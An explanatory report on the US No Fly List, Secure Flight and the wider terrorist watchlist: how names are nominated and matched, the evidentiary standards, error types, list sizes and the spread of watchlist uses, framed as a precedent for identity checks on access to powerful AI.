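# No-fly lists, Secure Flight and identity checks for access to powerful AI

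## What are the No Fly List and Secure Flight?

The No Fly List is the US government's unpublished list of people who may not board a commercial aircraft flying to, from, within or over the United States. Through its Secure Flight programme, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is in charge of airport security, compares every passenger's details with that list and several related ones before the passenger can board. The present system began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Earlier no-fly lists were not robust and proved ineffective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*. Since 2025 AI companies and the US government have begun to check people's identities before letting them use some powerful AI models. Air travel is an older case of the same arrangement, and people now discuss it as a precedent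 because its errors, complaints and lawsuits are on record.

### One booking, from airline to boarding pass

Passengers booking a US domestic flight must give the airline their full name, date of birth and gender. The airline also asks for a Redress Number and a Known Traveler Number, if they have them. The government gives the first to people who have complained about their screening, and the second to people it has approved in advance for lighter screening. Under TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), the regulation that set up the programme, the airline must send these details to TSA about 72 hours before departure, or as soon as it has them if the passenger books later.

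TSA's computers compare the passenger's details with the watchlist, and TSA then tells the airline to print an ordinary boarding pass, print one marked for enhanced screening, or print nothing until the passenger comes to the airport and resolves the matter there. TSA's *Secure Flight basics*, a public information page from 2013, put the share of passengers cleared before they reached the airport at more than 99 percent. That is the agency's own figure, and it measures how rarely passengers are delayed rather than how accurately they are screened, since a dangerous person who was not on the watchlist would also count as cleared.

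If a passenger's details resemble those of someone on a watchlist, a TSA analyst reviews the case and may ask the body that keeps the list to confirm the match. This is often enough to tell the two people apart. If it isn't, the passenger has to show an unexpired government document with her full name, photograph and date of birth, and the airline sends the new information to TSA. Sometimes an airline employee also describes her to TSA by phone. She gets her boarding pass if TSA concludes that she is someone else, or that she is on a list whose members may fly after a closer search, but not if she is on the No Fly List.

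The check also covers some people who are not flying. A father who wants to walk his young daughter to the gate gives the airline the same three details, and TSA compares them with the same list.

Airlines used to do this matching themselves, using copies of the lists that the government supplied. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended that TSA take over, Congress ordered the change in 2004, and by the end of 2010 TSA was doing the matching for every airline the rule covers. The programme still uses the same basic data. In its *Intent To Request Extension From the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), TSA announced that it would seek to renew its permission to collect them.

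### The watchlist, its subsets and the programme that uses them

People use "the no-fly list" to mean any of three things. The first is the terrorist watchlist, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset (until recently Database), the government's consolidated file on known or suspected terrorists. The government does not publish its size, but press reports put it at about two million people at the end of 2023. The No Fly List is one subset of that file, with stricter criteria for inclusion. Secure Flight is a screening system rather than a list. It compares passengers with parts of the watchlist, and it could work with quite different lists.

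What happens to a person on the watchlist depends on which subset they are in, and being on the list does not by itself keep anyone off an aircraft. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the subsets and their effects on "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents. Most subsets use the "reasonable suspicion" standard, which requires less evidence than the probable cause police need for an arrest.

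| Subset | Who is in it | What can follow for a US person |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and also pose a threat of certain terrorist acts | No boarding of any flight that arrives in, leaves or flies over the United States |
| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | Enhanced screening at the airport, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
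| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the extra Selectee criteria | Possibly the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard and fall into the default subset | For permanent residents, possible refusal of citizenship or of entry to the country |
| Watchlist exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to a known or suspected terrorist | For citizens, possible refusal of benefits such as low-risk airport screening; for permanent residents, possible extra vetting |

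*Source: GAO.*

The people in the bottom row are on the terrorist watchlist because of whom they know, although the government does not reasonably suspect them of terrorism. They still face consequences, though milder ones.

The government created the Expanded Selectee List after a terrorist tried and failed to set off an explosive on a US-bound flight on December 25, 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database and Preventing Terrorist Travel* (2016) describes the list as including every watchlist record that has a first name, a last name and a date of birth and is not already on the No Fly or Selectee lists. If the list still works this way, a person may be on it rather than in the default subset because their record is more complete, not because anyone considers them more dangerous. At the time of the report, TSA had not said publicly when it used the expanded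 list and when it used the ordinary Selectee List.

Travellers who get extra screening or are refused boarding cannot conclude that they are on the watchlist, because other causes can look much the same to them. TSA picks some passengers for extra screening at random. It also applies risk criteria to people who may not be on the watchlist, as GAO noted in 2014, and can treat them as selectees on that basis. Airlines also refuse passengers for their own reasons, such as unruly behaviour on an earlier flight.

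### Who does what

A listing starts when an agency nominates a person, which means proposing that they be added to the watchlist. Intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement make these nominations, and their staff come across names in intelligence reports and case files. Where a nomination goes next depends on the kind of terrorism involved.

International cases go to the National Counterterrorism Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The center keeps identities and the reasons for suspicion in a classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment, and passes on the names that qualify. The FBI alone investigates purely domestic cases and makes those nominations.

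Both routes end at the Threat Screening Center (TSC), which was called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025. The FBI runs it with staff from several agencies. President George W. Bush created it by directive in 2003 because federal agencies had kept many separate watchlists and did not necessarily share or compare them. The TSC accepts or rejects each nomination, maintains the watchlist and decides who receives which parts of it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) shows that TSA receives the No Fly, Selectee and Expanded Selectee lists, while other portions go to border officers, consulates, police forces and military bases, among others.

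Airlines collect passenger data, which TSA compares with the list before telling the airline what to do. The airlines carry out TSA's instructions but have no say in who is on the list. TSA also administers the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), the official channel for complaints about screening.

The watchlist itself is unclassified so that many agencies can use it. For that reason, its records contain only identifying details: names, dates of birth, and sometimes fingerprints, photographs or iris scans. The Congressional Research Service found that it holds none of the derogatory information behind a listing. Officials elsewhere have already decided, perhaps years before, whether the person is dangerous. The airport check only establishes whether a traveler is the person in the record. An airline employee who turns a traveler away would not know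 the reason and cannot explain it.

### Access by identity

Secure Flight is a large example of an identity gate, a rule that makes access to a service depend on who the user is shown to be. A gatekeeper establishes who someone is, looks that person up, and grants or refuses entry according to the record. Each step can fail separately. A forged passport can defeat the identity check, the lookup can return an incorrect record, and a careless clerk can admit or refuse someone against what the record shows.

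The No Fly List is a ban list, which admits everyone except the people on it, much as a casino turns away gamblers it has barred. The government has to identify dangerous people first, and the list does not stop anyone the government has never noticed. An approval list admits only people whom someone has cleared beforehand, such as laboratory staff with badges. Because applicants have to get themselves cleared, this kind of list keeps out unknown attackers, but also harmless people who lack the right papers, applied too late or did not want to answer the questions.

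American airports also have an approval list, TSA PreCheck. Its members pass a background check, which includes a search of watchlist information, and then use faster lanes where they keep their shoes and belts on and their laptops in their bags. TSA still applies random measures and doesn't guarantee anyone the quicker screening. Schlappig (2026), in *Cool*, reported in September that members could now also go through security at 13 airports without a flight to catch.

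A traveller left off the PreCheck list may wait longer in a queue, while one on the No Fly List cannot board the flight. This difference probably explains why a connection to a suspect can be enough to refuse someone PreCheck, whereas putting someone on the No Fly List requires suspicion of that person and a specific kind of threat. Secure Flight handles both kinds of list and a third, the Cleared List. This holds people whom TSA has previously confused with someone on the watchlist, so that it does not repeat the mistake.

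Airports check what passengers carry and what they do, as well as who they are. A metal detector responds to objects, whoever is carrying them, and other rules prohibit actions such as trying to force a cockpit door. These checks can stop an attacker nobody has heard of, provided that the equipment can detect the weapon. An identity check can stop a known suspect who is carrying nothing dangerous, but not an unknown person with a bomb. Enhanced screening combines the two, since the passenger's identity determines how thoroughly TSA searches for objects.

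### Three kinds of error, and due process

A complaint about being "wrongly on the no-fly list" may concern either of two mistakes. GAO discusses both under the heading of misidentification, but they have different causes and fixes.

A false match occurs when the system matches an unlisted person to someone on the list. In 2006 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* brought together twelve men named Robert Johnson who had all experienced trouble at airports, most likely because another Robert Johnson had been convicted in a bomb plot.

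A wrongful listing is one where the person was listed by mistake or on inadequate grounds, or is still listed after the grounds have lapsed. For example, a man might still be listed because nobody has revisited his record, even though he broke off contact with a terrorism suspect years ago.

GAO also describes a case in between, in which officials sometimes enter an innocent traveller's identifying details in a real suspect's record. This belongs with wrongful listings, because the matching works correctly and still stops the wrong person. TSA made date of birth and gender compulsory at booking to reduce false matches. That was a sensible remedy for the Robert Johnsons, but collecting more data at booking does not help anyone whose own record is wrong.

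A missed threat is a person the system was meant to stop but didn't, such as the man who boarded a flight on December 25, 2009 planning to blow it up. If TSA accepts looser resemblances between names, it will catch more suspects who vary their spelling, but it will also make more false matches, stopping innocent people with similar names. Requiring closer resemblances has the opposite effect.

A system this large can be expected to make mistakes of all these kinds, so it matters whether the person affected can get them corrected. Procedural due process is the constitutional requirement that government follow a fair procedure when it takes away someone's liberty or property, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. A citizen barred from flying would receive it if the government told her that she was listed, gave her the reasons, and considered her response before deciding whether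 to keep her on the list. The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is on the watchlist, because it says disclosure could expose its sources and alert suspects. US persons who have been denied boarding because they are on the No Fly List are a partial exception, and may learn their status by applying to DHS TRIP.

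## On what evidence is a person listed?

To put someone on the terrorist watchlist, officials need reasons to suspect the person and details that let a screener recognise them. The nominating agency supplies this information, and analysts elsewhere in the government check it. No judge takes part, and the person normally does not know it is happening.

### From a tip to a record

Suppose a foreign intelligence service tells a US embassy that Daniel, a 27-year-old American, has twice met a man it believes recruits for an armed group. Daniel also sent the man $400, for a purpose nobody has established, and asked in an online forum how people cross the nearby border.

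Embassy staff can start a nomination themselves. The original tip may come from almost anyone, including members of the public, and a social media post can be enough to start the process, according to Good Morning America's *How 'the Terrorist Watch List' Works*.

Because Daniel's contacts are abroad, his case goes to the National Counterterrorism Center. The fullest public account of what happens there is the *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance*, an interagency rulebook that the news site The Intercept obtained and published in 2014. Some of its details may now be out of date.

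Under that guidance, the center's analysts weighed all the information they had, including past conduct, current actions and credible intelligence about what the person might do next. They could keep a record in their classified database based on quite limited information. They passed the person's identifying details to the Threat Screening Center (TSC) only if the grounds for suspicion and the identifying details both met the watchlist's minimum standards, or if an exception applied. When the nominating agency called someone a "known" terrorist, the analysts presumed this was correct unless they had specific and credible information against it.

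At the TSC, an analyst reviewed every request to add, change or delete a record. Specialists in particular lists, including one from TSA for the No Fly List, advised on the standards. If the TSC refused a record, the nominating agency could send more information and argue its case again. Once the TSC accepts a record, the screening agencies receive it within seconds.

The FBI sends purely domestic cases straight to the TSC. GAO notes that the FBI is supposed to close its investigation and ask the TSC to remove the person if it later finds no link to terrorism.

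The guidance also had an emergency procedure. If a suspect was about to travel, an agency could phone its nomination to the TSC at night and send the supporting documents within 72 hours.

Reviewers rarely reject a nomination. From fiscal year 2009 to 2013, agencies made 1,558,710 nominations and reviewers rejected 14,183, or 0.9 percent, according to figures the Congressional Research Service took from a government court filing. The rate may be low because agencies prepare their cases well or because reviewers defer to them. It is also hard to interpret because a "nomination" can be any proposed change to a record, even a deletion, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2024.

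In 2016 a watchlist record needed only a last name and one other detail, such as a first name or a date of birth. For the No Fly and Selectee lists, the 2013 guidance also required a full date of birth, although officials could waive this in urgent cases. The current requirements are secret and vary by subset of the watchlist. A record with only a first and last name might describe thousands of people, so the minimum requirement affects how many people the system later stops by mistake.

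### Reasonable suspicion and stronger standards

The reasonable-suspicion standard, as GAO describes it, covers anyone known or reasonably suspected to be engaging in terrorism, to have engaged in it, or to intend to. The conduct can be anything "constituting, in preparation for, or in aid or in furtherance of" terrorism, so the standard includes people who help or fund terrorism as well as those who carry out attacks.

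Officials have to point to "articulable facts", specific facts they can put into words, and may draw rational inferences from them. A guess or a hunch is not supposed to be enough, but the 2013 guidance did not require irrefutable evidence.

Daniel probably meets this standard. The two meetings, the payment and the question about the border are specific facts, and an analyst could reasonably infer from them that he is preparing to join the group or helping to fund it.

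Police probably could not arrest Daniel on the same facts. Probable cause requires a fair probability that the person has committed a particular crime, and nothing here shows that the $400 was for the group, or even that Daniel knew who the man was. The man may have been his landlord, and the money rent. If investigators found a message from Daniel telling the man to spend the money on rifles, they would likely have probable cause.

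Clear and convincing evidence is an even higher standard, which requires a claim to be highly probable. US courts require it before a state can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. Daniel's case falls far short of it because the innocent explanation is about as plausible as the guilty one.

The US government can classify someone as a "known" terrorist without a conviction. The definition that the Congressional Research Service reproduced in 2016 included anyone whom US or foreign authorities had arrested for or charged with a terrorism-related crime. Someone arrested by a government that calls its opponents terrorists would seem to qualify, unless an American analyst had reason to discount the arrest.

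The same definition included members of organisations the government has formally designated as terrorist, so a new designation can make many more people eligible at once. Nagle (2026), in *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists*, reported that the two departments designated three more groups in November 2026, all Guatemalan drug traffickers. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reported that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists along the Canadian and Mexican borders that year, and attributed the increase to cartel designations. This count can therefore rise even if the number of people planning attacks stays the same.

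To be put on the No Fly List, a person must meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and also pose one of two threats. According to GAO, the first is a threat of committing an act of terrorism against an aircraft, the homeland, or a US government facility abroad and its staff. The second is a threat of engaging in a violent act of terrorism that the person is capable of carrying out. Neither threat has to involve a plane. Daniel would probably stay off the No Fly List unless officials learned something more, such as that he had trained with explosives.

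These criteria describe the threat but don't specify how strong the evidence of it must be. This matters because the No Fly List has the harshest consequences, and the plaintiffs in *Latif v. Holder*, the main court challenge to the list, argued for a higher standard of proof.

### People who do not meet the standard

The Watchlist Exceptions subset, whose members do not meet the standard, goes mainly to the Departments of State and Homeland Security for visa and immigration checks. The *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* shows who qualified in 2013:

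- the foreign spouses and children of foreign terrorists, because immigration law can bar them from the country;
- associates who had a defined relationship with a suspect but whose part in the suspect's activities was unknown;
- non-citizens, including permanent residents, with a possible link to terrorism but too little evidence against them to meet the standard;
- people whom sources had described with words such as "extremist" or "militant".

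Other relatives, such as a suspect's brother, stayed in the classified database and were not added to the watchlist unless officials had separate information against them. So if Daniel has a brother, the brother should not be listed just for being related to him.

These exceptions are easier to defend for visas than for other purposes. A consular officer who learns that an applicant is close to a suspect can ask more questions, and a government has wide discretion over which foreigners it admits. But GAO found that TSA also receives this subset for vetting transport workers and PreCheck applicants, who include US citizens.

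In 2013 the White House could also move whole categories of people up the lists. If credible intelligence indicated that attackers would come from a certain category, the president's homeland security adviser could add everyone in it who was already in the government's files to the No Fly List. Senior national security officials had to agree in writing within 72 hours, or the Terrorist Screening Center would remove anyone against whom there was no individual evidence. They could approve the measure for up to 30 days at a time and renew it. Officials were to review the Americans affected only after the upgrade had taken effect.

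Officials are not supposed to list anyone solely for activity that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and worship, or solely for race, ethnicity, national origin or religion. Daniel's question in the forum is probably protected speech, so it could not put him on the watchlist by itself, but it can count against him together with the meetings and the payment. An outsider who cannot see the file cannot tell how much weight the question carried. The rule also does little about an agent who gives one reason and acts on another. The Muslim plaintiffs in *Tanzin v. Tanvir* alleged roughly this when they sued over what they called retaliation for refusing to become informants.

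### Getting stale records off the list

New information can remove the grounds for suspicion. Daniel might explain the $400 to an FBI agent's satisfaction, or the foreign service might admit that it had confused the recruiter with someone else. Even then, Daniel's record stays until an official acts on that information.

The TSC reviews its records continually and is supposed to review those of US persons twice a year. An agency can also ask for the removal of someone it nominated. If several agencies have contributed to a record, the counterterrorism center tries to get them to agree, although under the 2013 guidance the TSC could remove a person from the watchlist without a consensus. The counterterrorism center could keep a cleared person in its own database, partly to prevent anyone from listing them again by mistake.

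If the FBI concluded that a person was not a terrorist but another agency still suspected them, the person might stay on the watchlist because of that agency's nomination. This may be right if the other agency knows something the FBI does not.

The reviews have gaps. In March 2025, GAO recommended that the counterterrorism center create a process for reviewing its nominations of US persons every year, and that the TSC start monitoring whether it was completing its twice-yearly reviews on time. Both recommendations were still open that August, as were 21 of the other 22. GAO looked only at US persons, who are a small minority of those listed, so its findings are little evidence of how well the government keeps everyone else's records.

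*Overview of Watchlisting System* (2018), a paper the government filed in court, also cites regular outside evaluation by inspectors general, GAO, Congress and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that oversees counterterrorism programmes. Such evaluations can find weaknesses in the process, but they are a poor way to find an individual record that should already have been removed. Some errors are clerical, as when an FBI agent put the Malaysian scholar Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly.

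### The dispute over prediction

Critics' main objection is that a No Fly listing depends on what a person might do, whereas an arrest concerns a crime that someone has probably committed. American Civil Liberties Union lawyers for the *Latif* plaintiffs argued that officials were predicting violence by people whom nobody had charged with a crime, using a method whose accuracy nobody had measured. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued as an expert witness for the plaintiffs that the government had not scientifically tested its predictions.

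The government answers that it cannot wait for proof of a crime if it is to prevent attacks. Someone in the early stages of a plot may have done nothing that a prosecutor could prove, and by the time he has, it may be too late to stop him. The usual example is the man who tried to blow up an airliner in December 2009. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, and he was in the classified database but not on the watchlist. A spokesman for the counterterrorism center told The Intercept that watchlisting was "an important part of our layered defense", which implies that officials do not expect it to work alone.

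Both sides can cite the case of Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016. Mateen was reportedly on the watchlist while the FBI was investigating him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016). Officials had therefore identified a dangerous man, but they misjudged him later, because the FBI had closed its investigation and he was no longer on the list when he attacked. Being on the No Fly List would not have stopped him from entering the nightclub in any case.

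One case is not enough to calculate an error rate, and the rate is hard to measure anyway, because if a listed man never attacks anyone, the listing may have stopped him or he may never have intended to. Researchers with access to the files could still learn something by counting how many people committed violence after coming off the list. The government has apparently not published such a study. Its argument is a good reason to act on less than proof, but it is not evidence that the government's predictions are accurate, and for now the public has to take their accuracy on trust.

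### Who is on the list?

The government seldom names anyone on the watchlist, but in August 2026 the State Department named an Iraqi woman on the list when it announced that it had revoked her visa. The previous administration had honoured her for fighting corruption. Mr. Sanctions' *Visa revocation of Iraqi national* (2026) reproduces the statement.

In January 2025, the oversight board reported that the watchlist included more than one million people, about 6,000 of them (well under one percent) Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

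In January 2023 a Swiss hacker, maia arson crimew, found a 2019 copy of the No Fly List on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional US airline. The copy had more than 1.5 million entries. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights organisation, analysed it in *Twenty Years Too Many* (2023) and estimated that over 98 percent of the entries were Muslim names.

That share is striking and fits what Muslim travellers have long complained of, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person can have many entries. The No Fly List had only about 64,000 identities in 2014, and the copy listed aliases and variant spellings separately. The Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout alone had more than a dozen entries. Many Arabic names can be spelled several ways in English, so they will take up more entries. A name is also an uncertain guide to religion, and the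 copy did not include the reasons for any listing.

Even a perfect count of Muslims on the list would not show whether officials treat them unfairly. In the years after 2001 the government was mainly looking for members of al-Qaeda and later Islamic State, so even a carefully made list would have been largely Muslim. To detect bias, one would need the files to compare people against whom agencies held similar evidence and see whether the Muslims among them were more likely to be listed. GAO interviewed two civil rights groups, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and the Arab American Anti-Discrimination Committee, about problems people had with the watchlist, but cautioned that its interviews could not support general conclusions.

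## How did the watchlist grow, and how did its uses spread?

By the latest official count, about 1.1 million people are on the terrorist watchlist. On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration's no-fly list had 12 people, according to a Senate committee report summarised by The Washington Times (2023). The State Department had a list of about 60,000 names, but the aviation agency never received it. The agency's former security chief told the 9/11 Commission in January 2004 that he had first heard of that list the day before, at one of the commission's hearings.

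By 2003, nine federal agencies kept a total of twelve watchlists. The consolidated list that replaced them began on December 1 of that year with about 120,000 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023).

### Counting people, names and records

The government seldom publishes watchlist totals, so most known figures come from audits, leaks, lawsuits and the occasional disclosure by a senator. They do not all count the same thing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007) counted records, and one person can have several. The secret government slides behind The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014) gave numbers of people, as did the figures Senator Dianne Feinstein disclosed in 2016, which the fact-checking site Gigafact repeats.

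| Date | List | Size | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Aviation agency's no-fly list | 12 | People | The Washington Times |
| December 2003 | Whole watchlist | About 120,000 | People | CBS News |
| 2006 | No Fly List | 44,000 | Names | The Intercept |
| April 2007 | Whole watchlist | Over 700,000 | Records | DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| Late 2009 | No Fly List | 4,000 | Names | The Intercept |
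| 2013 | No Fly List | 47,000 | People | The Intercept |
| August 2013 | Whole watchlist | 680,000 | People | The Intercept |
| 2016 | No Fly List | About 81,000 | People | Gigafact |
| 2016 | Whole watchlist | About 1 million | People | Gigafact |
| 2017 | Whole watchlist | 1,160,000 | People | CBS News |
| 2019 | Leaked copy of the No Fly List | Over 1.5 million | Entries, with aliases separate | Council on American-Islamic Relations |
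| December 2023 | Whole watchlist | At least 1.8 million | Records | The Washington Times |
| December 2023 | Whole watchlist | About 2 million | People | CBS News |
| August 2024 | Whole watchlist | About 1.1 million | People | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |

The leaked 2019 copy contains many aliases, so its total is not comparable with the counts of people. The table's most recent count of people on the No Fly List is from 2016, ten years ago, and included fewer than 1,000 US citizens.

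Press reports also sometimes confuse the watchlist with the classified database that feeds it, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment. That database grew from about 550,000 people in March 2010 to 1.1 million at the end of 2013, according to PBS's *U.S. database of suspected terrorists doubled in recent years* (2014). The watchlist itself later reached the same figure by coincidence.

The hardest figures to reconcile are the last two, from CBS News and the oversight board, which are only eight months apart.

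Part of the gap may come from the units used. The Senate committee's total for the month of the CBS story was 1.8 million *records*, and if CBS's sources also meant records, the number of people was lower. The committee's total also included "exception records" on relatives of terrorists and others who do not meet the usual standard, which another count might leave out.

The FBI may also have removed many people. It told CBS News that it had recently begun to require more identifying details for each person and would remove people whose files did not meet the new requirement. Just Security, citing the board's report, describes a similar change in which the agencies introduced a new kind of identifying data in 2023 and applied it to the whole watchlist in 2024. The dates fit, so removals probably explain much of the drop, but the FBI did not say how many people it removed, and its statement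 does not prove the cause.

Such a purge would mean that several hundred thousand people had been on the watchlist with too little information to identify them reliably. If the gap instead comes from how the list was counted, the watchlist has hardly changed in size since 2017.

A newer count may not come soon. President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members days after it published its report, and by April 2026 only one member was left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In December 2025 Representative Joaquin Castro introduced a bill that would make the FBI report to Congress every year on the US persons it lists, but Congress.wiki's *Terrorist Watchlist Modification Review Act* (2025) shows no progress since then.

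### Why lists grow

Most officials who decide whom to list would lean towards listing, because they can expect hearings and press coverage if they leave out a future attacker. They will rarely hear about a harmless person they listed, since that person usually doesn't know and the file is secret.

The auditors who check the watchlist add to this pressure. In 2007 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General wrote that even one missing suspect was "a serious matter", and devoted much of its summary to 20 records that had not reached the right screening systems. Its report also mentions 2,118 records that should not have been on the watchlist. The center identified the batch containing them in September 2006 and deleted them the following April. The delay probably did little harm, since no screening system was receiving the records, but it shows how long even an uncontroversial deletion could take.

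The failed bombing of December 2009 made omissions look even more dangerous. The Obama administration loosened the criteria for the No Fly List, which grew from 4,000 names to 47,000 people in about four years. From 2010 to 2013, according to The Intercept, the National Counterterrorism Center created more than 430,000 records on people in its classified database and deleted 50,000.

Some officials also seem to have treated growth as an achievement. When the classified database reached one million people in 2013, an internal document described this as "a milestone" and a tribute to the unit's hard work. Michael German, a former FBI agent and critic of the system, told The Intercept that agencies get more resources by invoking terrorism. The document doesn't prove that anyone added names to look productive, but a unit that saw growth as an achievement would have had little reason to shrink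 the database.

Removing people takes staff time, which tends to go to new cases. Courthouse News (2009) reported on an audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, which found that 35 percent of the 68,669 suspects listed by the FBI were on the list because of outdated information. The FBI failed to update 67 percent of the records that needed changing, and it kept one person on the list five years too long. Much later, officials told CBS News that they still had too few staff to audit every file regularly. Russ Travers, who helped create the watchlist, said he was sure that many people on it were dead. The oversight board confirmed in 2025 that the government prioritizes acquiring new information over reviewing old information.

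Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation, and some of the problem was ordinary bad record-keeping. An earlier audit, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Audit faults FBI's role in watch list* in March 2008, found that the FBI had kept innocent people on the list long after clearing them, but had also left real threats off or added them late. If the FBI had feared omissions above all else, it would at least have added those people on time.

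The threat also grew. By 2013 the government had listed 3,200 people in connection with the war in Syria, including 715 Europeans and Canadians and 41 Americans, so even a very careful list would have grown in those years. The threat explains later growth less well. Islamic State lost the last of its territory in 2019, yet CBS's figures nearly double between 2017 and 2023. This comparison is suggestive at best, because US assessments described the threat as rising again by 2023 and the 2023 figure may not be a count of people.

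### When the list shrank

The No Fly List shrank by about nine-tenths between 2006 and late 2009, so officials must have had concerns other than leaving someone off.

CBS obtained a copy of the list in 2006 and found 44,000 names on it, including Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, and the head of Lebanon's parliament. Airport screeners also stopped Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative John Lewis because their names resembled watchlist entries. The Intercept attributes the cut to the public backlash. For a few years, then, an official could get into trouble for listing too many people. The incentive explanation still holds, because officials are usually blamed for listing too few.

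Officials shortened the No Fly List, whose effects the public could see, while the watchlist as a whole kept growing. In 2007 it was still gaining more than 20,000 records a month, which supports this reading. Some of the people taken off the No Fly List may have been moved to another subset, where they would get extra searches instead of being refused boarding.

The list was near its shortest when the bomber boarded his flight in December 2009. He was not on the watchlist at all, so the cuts had not let him through. But after the attack, leaving someone off was again more embarrassing than wrongly including someone, and within four years the list was longer than it had been before the cuts.

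The drop between 2023 and 2024, if it was real, is harder to attribute to embarrassment. Senators, civil liberties groups and people who had sued were critical at the time, but there was nothing comparable to a president's name appearing on the No Fly List. The FBI said that better identifying details would reduce cases of mistaken identity. Previously, a record with few such details stayed until someone decided to remove it, and that person could later be blamed. The new rule would remove the record unless someone could add to it, so no official had to vouch for anyone's innocence. A general rule of this kind may be the easiest way to shorten a watchlist, but it removes people for lack of data, so an innocent person with a detailed record would stay on the list.

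### From airports to traffic stops and passports

The watchlist was meant for more than airports from the start. Bush's 2003 directive covered visa applicants, people arriving at the border and drivers stopped by local police. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that agencies were screening about 270 million people a month by early 2007. Since then, more kinds of decisions have come to depend on the watchlist.

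The list spreads easily because the Threat Screening Center (TSC) sends its records to databases that other officials already use. For instance, a police officer who runs a driver's name through the FBI's national crime database also searches watchlist records. The center can serve a new user by sending data to one more system, without anyone having to reinvestigate the listed people.

According to GAO's 2025 account, the watchlist's uses include passports, visas, immigration benefits, security clearances, background investigations, transport workers' credentials, expedited airport screening, and checks on buyers of firearms and explosives. The effect of a listing varies widely among these uses. At a traffic stop, the officer sees a warning to approach with caution and call the TSC, and the FBI tells officers not to let the driver know about the listing. In a firearms check, being on the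 watchlist does not by itself bar the sale under federal law, even if the government considers the buyer too dangerous to fly. Feinstein proposed letting the attorney general block such sales, but the Senate voted the proposal down in June 2016.

Travers told CBS News that a listing does not mean someone is a terrorist, only that an agency has said, "This person needs a closer look." That is a reasonable basis for searching a suitcase, but a much weaker one for refusing someone a credential he needs for work. The standard of evidence is no higher when the consequences are more serious.

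The government also shares the watchlist with foreign governments and some private bodies. In 2019 government lawyers disclosed in *Elhady v. Kable*, a challenge to the wider watchlist, that more than 1,400 private entities had permission to use watchlist data through the FBI's crime database. They included police forces at private universities, hospital security staff and private prisons. The government said each had to have a connection to criminal justice, as a campus police force does, but this still allows a large number of people to see who is listed. The Senate committee's 2023 report gave a figure of more than 500 entities, including college police, though the two totals may not cover the same kinds of organisation.

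In lawsuits, people have blamed the watchlist for failed job checks, arrests at gunpoint and interrogation by foreign intelligence services. Just Security also reports claims of frozen bank accounts. These are mostly allegations, and they are hard to prove or disprove because the government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny a listing. Wide sharing also makes mistakes harder to undo, because the TSC can delete a name from its own dataset but may have no way to make a foreign police force remove it from its records.

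### New kinds of threat

The TSC replaced "Terrorist" with "Threat" in its name in March 2025, years after its work had expanded beyond terrorism. A 2015 directive added international organised crime, and by 2023 the center's overseers also ran a separate list of about 40,000 people with suspected links to it. Border officers use the organised-crime data, but TSA does not use it to screen passengers, according to The Washington Times.

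In October 2017 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which told agencies to share information on several kinds of "threat actor" besides terrorists, such as hackers, foreign spies, international criminals and weapons proliferators. In August 2025 GAO still described the watchlist as a dataset of people with a connection to terrorism, so the new name did not in itself add hackers or spies to it. The government probably widened the watchlist more by designating drug cartels as terrorist organisations.

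Trump's second administration restarted the numbering of these memoranda, so a second NSPM-7, issued in September 2025, covers domestic terrorism and organised political violence. The center got its new name six months earlier, so this memorandum can't be the reason for it. The memorandum could affect who is on the watchlist, because it directs the FBI's terrorism task forces towards domestic networks, and the FBI makes all the purely domestic nominations. Civil liberties groups fear that investigators will treat protest as terrorism. The administration says the memorandum targets violence and the people who organise and fund it.

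### The end of Quiet Skies

TSA also used to give extra screening to some passengers who were on no watchlist. Its Quiet Skies programme selected them using rules based on intelligence about travel patterns, and air marshals sometimes watched them on board. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the programme in June 2025. Her department said it cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single attack. It also accused the Biden administration of using the programme to target opponents and spare friends.

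The inspector general of the same department had already found in 2020 that TSA was not properly measuring whether Quiet Skies worked, so the complaint about its value has some independent support. There is less evidence for the political charge. Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who had turned against her party, came under the programme in 2024. William Shaheen, the husband of a Democratic senator, received an exemption after she contacted TSA.

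Gabbard called her treatment retaliation. It might have been, or her travel might have matched a rule. TSA said at the time that a match was not evidence against anyone. Senator Shaheen's office said the senator had complained about invasive searches and had not known that her husband was on any list. The two cases show that influence could help a traveller, but not that officials chose targets for political reasons.

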